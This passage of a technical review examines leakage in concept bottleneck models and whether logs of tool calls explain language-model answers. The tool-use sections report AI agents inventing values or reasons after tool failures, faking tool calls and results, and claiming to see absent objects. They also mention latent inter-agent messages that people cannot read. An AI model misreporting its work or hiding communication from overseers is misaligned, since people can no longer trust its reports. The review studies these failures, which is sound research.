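The design also lets people correct predicted concepts. If a radiologist sees that a reported bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change the value, and the classifier recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the average error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the lowest error, as expected, because its classifier had learned from true values.

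However, in one jointly trained model with a very low $\lambda$, replacing every predicted concept value with the true one slightly increased the error. The classifier evidently relied on information in the predicted values that the true values lacked.

### How a probability can carry the answer

Suppose a model has to tell zebras, tigers, lions and horses apart, and all four are equally common. Its encoder reports the probability that the animal is striped. After joint training, it might report these values:

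| Animal | Striped | Hoofed | Reported probability of "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | 0.99 |
| Tiger | yes | no | 0.51 |
| Lion | no | no | 0.49 |
| Horse | no | yes | 0.01 |

Every report is correct when rounded to yes or no, so the encoder scores 100% on the concept. But the classifier can also identify the animal every time, which nobody could do from the stripes alone. A reader would take 0.51 to mean that the encoder had low confidence about the stripes, when the value encodes that the animal is a tiger.

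Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage using mutual information. The mutual information $I(A; B)$ is the average number of bits that $A$ reveals about $B$, where one bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the encoder's report and $Y$ the answer. Task leakage means that the report reveals more about the answer than the true value does:

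$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Inter-concept leakage means that it reveals more about another concept:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

In the example, naming one of four animals takes two bits. Knowing whether the animal is striped supplies one bit, but the report supplies both, so one bit leaks. The report also reveals whether the animal has hooves, since values near 0 or 1 mean hooves and values near one half mean none. Stripes alone reveal nothing about hooves, so if "hoofed" is also on the list of concepts, this is another bit of leakage.

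This makes corrections risky. If someone sees a tiger and correctly changes 0.51 to 1, the classifier receives a value that it associates with zebras, and its answer changes from right to wrong.

### The first evidence of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. Joint training gave an average error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, so the jointly trained model's value for the concept must have carried much more information about the patient's arthritis than the concept's name suggested. Independent training gave an error of 0.79, close to the error from the true value.

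They listed predicting the answer from the concepts alone as one aim of these models, which is close to the last condition of composability, and concluded that independent training might be the only way to achieve this aim. They also used heat maps to check which pixels each concept depended on. They found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, but cautioned that heat maps might be unsuited to this kind of model.

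Leakage can occur even if the encoder never learns what the task is. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a four and the probability that it was a five, using images that contained neither. They then trained a classifier to tell from these two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. The classifier was right 69% of the time, although the true concept labels were "no" for every image and would have allowed only guessing, at 50%. The probabilities contain extra information because they depend on how much an image resembles a four or a five, which differs between, say, a nine and a zero.

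Mahinpei and colleagues also tested an incomplete list of concepts. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the list included only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ it depends on the third. The model's score was the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, and the best possible score from the true values of the two listed concepts is 0.875. Joint training reached 0.999, so the reports on those concepts must have carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the slot did not consistently represent that concept.

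The obvious remedy is to round each probability to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on made-up data whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Accuracy was high with probabilities but fell to about 50% with rounded values, the correct result for uninformative concepts. Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, which the paper partly restored by averaging the rounded predictions of several random variants of the encoder. Mahinpei and colleagues doubted that rounding fully solves the problem, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a good deal about an image.

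### Measuring leakage

Leakage can be entirely invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models in which both models were about as accurate as each other on concepts and on answers, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The last column of the table shows how far each model's accuracy then fell below that of a classifier trained on true concepts.

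| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99.3%, 99.5% | 99.0%, 99.1% | 0, 30.1 points |
| dSprites | 99.3%, 99.2% | 96.5%, 96.5% | 0, 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0, 67.4 points |

Both models in the last pair looked perfect, but true concepts ruined the answers of one of them.

To measure task leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues subtract $I(C_i; Y)$ from $I(\hat{C}_i; Y)$ and divide by the number of bits needed to identify the answer. The zebra example would score $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$. A similar score measures how much more information the reports contain about each other than the true concepts do. In each pair above, the scores identified the model that handled corrections worse. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between task leakage and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to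 0.84.

Leakage increased when concept labels had little weight in training, when the message format could carry more information than a yes-or-no concept needs, and when the list of concepts was incomplete. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

Another cause of leakage is a classifier that is too simple. Developers often choose a linear classifier because people can read its weights, but this choice can make the messages harder to interpret. If the right answer depends on a combination of concepts, a linear classifier can't compute it from their true values, and training tends to store the combination in the reported values instead. The simpler classifier increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

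These scores examine one concept or one pair at a time, so they can miss information that only a combination carries. Suppose two reports each fall slightly above or below their proper values, and the answer is "yes" if both deviate in the same direction. Neither report alone contains extra information about the answer or the other report, so both scores could be zero, yet a classifier that receives both reports could still work out the answer. Low scores therefore make extra information less likely but don't rule it out.

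### The case against leakage, and a defence of it

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the harm. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors routinely assess in a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. If training stores signs of spread in the number for the grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly change that information too. A doctor who reads the concepts without changing them can't tell that spread affected the recommendation.

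They advise first checking whether the true concepts are enough to predict the answer. If the concepts aren't enough, and no more labelled ones are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that this would rule out most practical uses. A list of concepts is complete if the input adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known ($I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$). Real lists are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. For example, if a list for classifying animals omits scales, a strict bottleneck will struggle to identify reptiles however well developers train it.

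The proposed alternative is benign leakage. Each message has a part $\bar{C}_i$ that states the concept and a remainder $R_i$ that carries other information. Leakage is benign if the remainders together, $R$, supply what the list lacks,

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

and if what each concept reveals about the answer stays in the part that an intervention changes. In the zebra example, the encoder could send "striped" as a plain yes or no and put the rest in a separate number. Correcting the stripes would then leave that number intact.

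To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures errors in the answer when true values replace all the predicted concepts. The classifier then has to use the concepts it receives, and the remainder only has to supply what the concepts lack. The paper proves that this term promotes the first condition under certain assumptions. For the second condition, it relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

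The main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 concepts instead of 112. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A leaky model, which could also pass along 500 unlabelled numbers, reached 73.3% when trained with the additional term. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model and responded better to corrections overall. Without the additional term, some leaky models hardly improved when given the true concepts.

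The approach works better for some designs than others. On an animal dataset with only 9 of 85 concepts, models whose corrections overwrote the leaked information became less accurate as more concepts were corrected, even with the additional term. Models that kept that information separate did not have this problem.

### Whether a good response to corrections makes a model predictable

An intervention tests how the answer changes when someone changes a concept, but composability requires that a person be able to predict the answer itself. Suppose two photographs produce the same 22 concept readings, while the 500 unlabelled numbers differ and the model names different species. Correcting a concept might improve both answers, but someone who sees only the concepts can't tell which species the model will name for each photograph.

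A rough calculation suggests how often this would happen. Suppose a person correctly predicts the leaky model's answer for a share $q$ of the photographs. The model is right on 73.3% of them, so the person's predictions must name the true species on at least $q - 26.7\%$. The independently trained model identifies the species from the concept readings in 47.6% of the photographs. If nobody can do better, $q$ is at most 74.3%, and the person would mispredict at least a quarter of the answers. The limit on $q$ would be higher if the readings themselves carried leaked information, or if a better method could identify the species in more photographs.

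Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a reader can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but argues that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. In a strict model, however, the list determines the model's answer even when it is too incomplete to determine the bird's true species. Anyone with the 22 readings and the classifier's weights could calculate that answer exactly, including when it is wrong, so a strict model meets the prediction condition in principle. In practice, the calculation involves 4,400 weights, one for each combination of concept and species, and the apartment experiments suggest that people struggle with as few as eight.

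The paper's other evidence about interpretability comes from the weights. For each species, it compared the five largest weights in the leaky model with those in the independently trained one. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two independently trained models and 2.01 for a leaky model without the additional training term. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its concepts in much the same way as the independently trained one, but it doesn't show that the concepts decide the answer, because many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. If each of the 500 unlabelled numbers added 0.02 to a species' score, they would add 10 in total, twice as much as five concepts that added 1 each.

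Parisini and colleagues found a further reason for caution when they studied concept embedding models, a leaky design that Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022. These models compute two lists of numbers from the input for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass on a blend of the two. Correcting a concept replaces the blend with one of the lists. On two of five datasets, the list for the concept's true value carried more information about the answer than the list for the false one. A correction can then improve the answer by selecting the more informative list, regardless of what the concept means. They conclude that a bad response to corrections reveals leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out.

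Whether a leaky model is better depends on what people need from it. A birdwatcher who wants the right species and can correct an obvious mistake about the wings would reasonably choose one, but a doctor who needs to know everything that influenced a recommendation would not. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that task leakage can be useful if developers control it, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

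The bird experiment used a linear classifier, so developers could also show how much the unlabelled numbers contributed to each species' score. Readers could then see when the named concepts were enough to determine the prediction, although the unlabelled numbers would remain unexplained.

### Bottlenecks added to finished networks

Labelling concepts for every training image takes a lot of work. Developers can instead take a trained network, learn a mapping from its internal values to concepts, and train a new classifier on the resulting concept values. The concept labels come from a different dataset or from a model trained on both images and text.

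Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that accurate answers are almost no evidence that such concepts mean anything. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, bottlenecks made of named concepts were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks made of the same number of random mixtures of the network's internal values. Enough random mixtures preserve nearly all the information in the original values, just as three different weighted sums of three numbers usually determine the numbers, so the classifier can be accurate without any meaningful concepts.

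They checked the concepts directly on simple pictures, sorted into 36 classes, that each show a single object with a known shape, colour and texture. For each bottleneck, they compared a trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right answer whenever the concepts are right.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
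| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, an image-and-text model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every case because it could adapt to wrong concepts. With labels from Grounding DINO, the fixed rule did barely better than guessing because it could not adapt. That bottleneck's 85% concept accuracy is misleading, probably because each picture lacks most of the concepts, so a mapping that seldom detects anything is still mostly right. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, so it might do much better on photographs.

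Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out during training. Systematic errors do not cancel out, so if a model labels every picture of water as containing a boat, the mapping learns to report a boat whenever there is water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a mapping faithful if it recovers the true concepts as well as possible, which resembles Subramanian and colleagues' module-wise faithfulness. They distinguish this from leakage. The fixed rule uses each reading only as a statement about its concept, so it can't exploit extra information, but it still gives wrong answers when the readings are wrong. The mapping learned from true labels on the task's own pictures made no concept errors, yet the trained classifier still used information beyond the concepts. So neither correctly named concepts nor an absence of leakage guarantees the other.

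### Training against leakage, and the cost for text

Developers who can measure leakage can also penalise it during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that classify text, or text and images together. Its penalty grows with the gap between how much information a predicted concept carries about the answer and how much the concept's label carries. The paper also replaces the linear classifier with one that learns a curve for each concept and adds up the results, much like the pneumonia model. This classifier is more flexible, and a reader can still plot each curve.

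The table compares their model with an independently trained one and with an ordinary network, all based on the smaller of two versions of CLIP. The last column gives the task leakage of the two concept models, in the same order.

| Task | No bottleneck | Independent | With leakage penalty | Task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, text | 90.6% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 0.028, 0.005 |
| DBpedia, text | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 0.027, 0.003 |
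| N24News, text and images | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 0.027, 0.005 |
| 15 bird species, text and images | 91.3% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 0.032, 0.026 |

The new model lost less than one percentage point on the three sets of articles but 12 points on birds. With the larger version of CLIP, it leaked more on birds than the independently trained model did (0.045 compared with 0.025), although Moreau and colleagues say that it had by far the lowest leakage on every dataset. When they tested corrections on N24News, the new model was the only one whose accuracy kept improving as they replaced more concepts.

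One example from N24News shows the penalty's effect. Early in training, the reported values for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, although the concept should hardly matter for any of them. Later, the three sets of values had nearly merged.

However, the measured leakage depends on the concept labels, which came from models rather than people. The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts for N24News, and other networks scored each article and image by its similarity to them. A similarity score for "athletic performance" may reveal more about an article's topic than the phrase suggests. The leakage score doesn't include this extra information, because it measures only information that isn't in the labels. The labels may also contain the kind of systematic errors that Schmalwasser and colleagues found.

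Moreau and colleagues' procedure for choosing concepts follows earlier research that built concept bottlenecks into large language models. Their results suggest that a bottleneck barely hurts performance when a model sorts short texts by topic, since a list of concepts can nearly determine the topic. Open-ended writing is probably much harder, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. A language model with such a list would have to write less well or pass on information that the list doesn't name.

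## Tool calls by language models: whether a readable record explains the answer

When a language model calls a tool, it has to express its request in named fields, much as a concept bottleneck represents an image with named concepts. The surrounding software can keep a readable record of each call and result. But the model also writes the final answer, and it can draw on much more than the record contains.

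### How a call works

The benchmark *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes a route-finding function. Suppose a visitor asks how long the metro takes from the hotel to the expo.

1. The developer has already given the model a schema, which declares the function's name, `calculate_route`, describes what it does, and lists its arguments: `origin`, `target` and `profile`, the means of transport.
2. The model writes a call that fits the schema: `calculate_route(origin="hotel", target="expo", profile="metro")`.
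3. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is working from: `{"distance_km": 9, "duration_min": 22}`.
4. The model writes the answer: "The metro takes about 22 minutes."

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, put this in symbols. For a call $c$, the tool $\tau$ returns $z = \tau(c)$, and the model $M$ then writes the answer

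$$y = M(q, s, c, z),$$

where $q$ is the question and $s$ is the developer's instructions. In the Estimate and Replace experiments, the function's output was the answer, so $y = z$. Here the result is only one of four inputs, and the model could disregard the 22 minutes and answer from memory.

The other difference is in how the model learns what the arguments mean. A network trained from scratch on travel times could learn to put the destination in the `origin` field, because a metro ride usually takes about as long in either direction. Its answers would be right, so end-task training wouldn't correct this reasoning shortcut. A language model has been trained on a great deal of code and documentation in which "origin" means the starting point, so it is more likely to fill in the field correctly even when a mistake wouldn't affect the answer.

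### Whether names and descriptions anchor the arguments

Several experiments show that models use these human meanings. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced the names of functions and arguments with uninformative labels such as "func_12". Performance fell by 3% on a set of tools with detailed descriptions, but to almost zero on two sets with generic descriptions. So a detailed description can make up for a meaningless name, but models struggle when both are uninformative.

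A misleading name also affects which tool a model chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), five models chose between two email tools that differed only in whether the recipient field was named `to` or `recipient_id`. They chose the tool with `to` in 90% to 99% of trials. When both tools had the same description of that field, the share fell to between 50% and 60%.

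People and models seem to find similar names clear. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) renamed 199 tools to suit what a model had learned in pretraining, and three people with software experience rated the new names clearer on average. "Figlet", for instance, became "ascii_converter". But the schema that declares the tools can override a name's usual meaning. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shuffled names across functions, and in five of seven models the internal signal for a tool followed the name declared in the schema rather than the one a reader would expect. A reader of the record therefore needs the schema as well.

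These experiments measured which tools models chose and how well they used them, but not whether arguments keep their documented meanings when developers train a model only on final answers. One could test this by using functions that return the same result when two arguments are swapped, as in the metro example, and checking whether swaps become more common during training.

### Changing a result and watching the answer

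*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of letting the model write the answer. In one task, models graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false and then giving a score. A fixed rule determined the score from the marks, so if the researchers changed a mark, only one new score was correct.

Averaged over twelve models, the score matched the model's own marks 63% of the time, but it matched the marks both before and after the researchers changed them only 46% of the time. The gap between these two rates was 18 to 24 percentage points on three of the four tasks and 7 points on the fourth. On a program-tracing task, the largest model's answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but it matched the trace both before and after editing only 16% of the time. The model probably computed the answer from the program itself.

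In a second version, eight models passed their marks to a tool that applied the rule, and the researchers counted the tool's output as the answer. The gap fell below three points in most cases, as one would expect, since the models could no longer override the result and only had to copy the marks correctly. Some of the smallest models still failed to copy them reliably, and two of these kept gaps of 26 and 18 points on the chemistry task.

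In most systems, the model writes the answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools and counted how often 14 models repeated the false content in their answers. The tools were web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. The last column covers only questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool.

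| Tool | Correct without the tool | Repeated the false content | Same, where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic program | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The tool results clearly influenced the model's answers, and often led it to replace correct ones. But when the arithmetic program's output was altered, the model repeated the altered output only about a third of the time. Ignoring a wrong result is sensible, but it makes the record less useful for predicting the answer.

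When the tool's results were unaltered, six of the models got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems right, so a reader could have predicted nearly every answer from the record. This is weak evidence that the answers came from the tool, because the models could solve most of the problems alone. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) found that an older model, GPT-4o, gave the same answer from memory as with tools on 83.6% of questions. When the two answers match, the record can't show which source the model used.

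Whether a model repeats an altered result can depend on where the result appears to come from. When Yang and colleagues presented altered arithmetic results as information from the user, six models repeated them 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when the results came from a tool. The two conditions also differed in whether the models could call tools, so the stated source may not explain the whole difference. For search results and summaries, the source made little difference.

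### Tools that return pictures

Some models that work with images can call a tool that returns an enlarged part of the picture. The record of these calls appears to show what the model looked at before answering. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* by returning a random part of the picture every time. The table shows accuracy on V*, a set of questions about small details.

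| Model | No tool | Requested part | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

The first three models did about as well with random parts as with the ones they had requested. The other three did much worse, partly because they kept requesting new parts until they reached the limit on calls. Mini-o3 reached the limit in 84.8% of runs. Forcing these models to answer at the limit recovered only part of the loss.

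Unchanged accuracy could hide changes in individual answers that cancel out, so the researchers also replaced single results. They measured the gap between the probabilities a model gave to the correct option and to the most probable wrong one. In DeepEyes, replacing the requested part with a random one changed this gap by less than 0.01 in 81% of calls. Calls widened the gap by an average of 0.41 with the real result and 0.36 with a random one, so most of the benefit came from making the call, whatever the tool returned. The study covered only open models and this one kind of tool.

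Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, checked what models wrote about the pictures a zoom tool returned. DeepEyes described the object in question as present in 98.8% of the pictures that didn't contain it. When the researchers repeated its training, the rate of this error rose from 51.7% to 100%, while accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They suggest that rewarding right answers does little to train a model to use the tool's result when it can answer without zooming in.

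Training a model to make the right calls doesn't solve this. CodeV's developers rewarded it for zooming in on the right place, yet it denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the pictures that contained it. Zhao and colleagues instead chose training questions that the current model answered better with the correct enlargement. Their model correctly judged whether the object was present 94.5% of the time. They also rewarded it for answering without the tool when it could and included unanswerable questions, so choosing questions that the enlargement helped with may not account for the whole improvement.

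Tool results matter more when a model has no other way to find the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six systems on 366 hard search questions for which some systems found the key evidence and others didn't. Those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The 2.2% rate shows that the systems could hardly ever answer from memory, although the comparison didn't test what happens when the search results are altered.

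Deleting results is another way to test their influence. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a list of search results and reruns the system from that point, keeping everything before it the same. The effect of removing a whole tool is harder to interpret. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that a database tool may both carry out a task and show the model how the database is organised. The study separates these two effects by adding a read-only substitute that shows the same information. In some cases, removing the tool seemed to make no difference because two large effects cancelled out.

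### Answers that don't match the record

An answer can be true even when nothing in the record supports it. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) checked the claims that 18 financial research systems made against both their recorded results and outside sources. A system using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than one using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but harder to explain from its record. Only 0.9% of the GPT-6 Astra system's responses contained a false claim that the record didn't support, compared with 41.7% for the DeepSeek system. But 14.78% of the GPT-6 Astra system's claims were true and unsupported by the record, compared with 1.48% for the DeepSeek system.

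Models also misreport results they can't use. Sethi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of a bank account, and had the tool return an unusable result each time. In 14.1% of cases, the model gave an unsupported value or invented a reason for withholding it. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". When the message format required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded, the overall rate fell to 0.87%. The test covered only unusable results.

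A wrong answer can also follow exactly from the record. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced tool faults into 2,100 runs with four models. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, most often after the tool had returned incomplete data. One model reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of the rows in the record, but the tool had returned only half the rows and the correct total was $48,750.

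Even when the record includes a check, it doesn't show that the answer depends on that check. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered results in data-analysis tasks, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop, but left the original tables intact. Some systems checked the data again and still gave the wrong answer, particularly when the researchers altered the results of the checks too.

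Who wrote the record also matters. *AgentAM* (2026) describes a model that advises on metal 3D printing. When its tools were disconnected, the model wrote imitation tool calls in 80.4% of 725 runs and also invented a result in 17.5%. The surrounding software can make this more likely. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 faulty runs in which commercial models had received no tool result. In 462 of them, the model had written a call and a final answer together, and the software had accepted the answer without running the call. A log of the functions that ran would expose both problems.

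Even an accurate log of tool calls omits some influences on the answer. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of a set of questions correctly, but only 63.5% when they were offered a related tool they didn't need. One model's score fell by 76 points although it called the tool in only 7.8% of these trials, so the tool's presence changed answers even when the model didn't call it.

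None of these experiments tested whether people could predict a model's answer from its record, which composability requires. Altering tool results shows whether they influence the answer, but to predict the answer, a person would also have to know when the model will follow them.

### Tracing a failure to one step

Many systems now divide a task among several language models, which pass each other messages and tool results. If the record explained what happened, a developer could use it to find the step that went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the decisive error is the earliest.

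In one study, three experts identified the decisive errors in 184 failures from 127 systems. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgments. The best automated methods identified the responsible component in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs showed what each component had written but not what it had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both, along with each system's design, for 220 failures in three systems. The table shows how often one automated method found the right component and step.

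| Information available | Component | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, with reruns | 67% | 33% |

These tests used older models, and newer ones may do better, but better models can't settle what counts as the cause. Suppose one component invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Correcting either mistake would have saved the task. A complete record can show both mistakes, but choosing one as the cause requires a convention. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the first component is responsible because its mistake came earlier. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the system could still have recovered until then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that several steps can qualify and follows the convention of choosing the earliest.

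### Natural language as an interface

The messages between these components are often ordinary sentences. Language is a useful interface because people and models already share it, and people can read the messages without working out a private code.

Critics object that communicating in words discards too much information, because a language model computes with long lists of numbers and has to reduce them to words before another model can read them. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) argues that this loses alternative lines of reasoning and uses many words to make sentences flow. *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that passing the numbers directly conveys a thousand to ten thousand times as much information per step. It grants that people can't read such messages without special tools, and reports that researchers increasingly favour language where people need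 to oversee the work and numbers elsewhere.

Losing information can help interpretability. If a component receives just a short message, that message is its only source of information about the particular case. In one test by Yang and colleagues, models answered questions about long documents from another model's report. When the report contained a false claim, the answer repeated it 94.7% of the time. A reader could predict the answer well from the report, but couldn't tell from the report alone why the other model had written it or whether it matched the document.

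Ambiguity is a more serious problem, because the sender and the receiver can interpret the same words differently. *Beyond tokens* attributes such misunderstandings to differences in background knowledge, assigned roles or terminology. If one component requests "the latest sales figures" from another, the second may return last month's figures when the first needed yesterday's. A schema with a date field would prevent this, but a schema can only make distinctions that its designer foresaw. Neither paper measures how often a person and the receiving model understand the same message differently, so it is unclear how often people interpret readable messages correctly.
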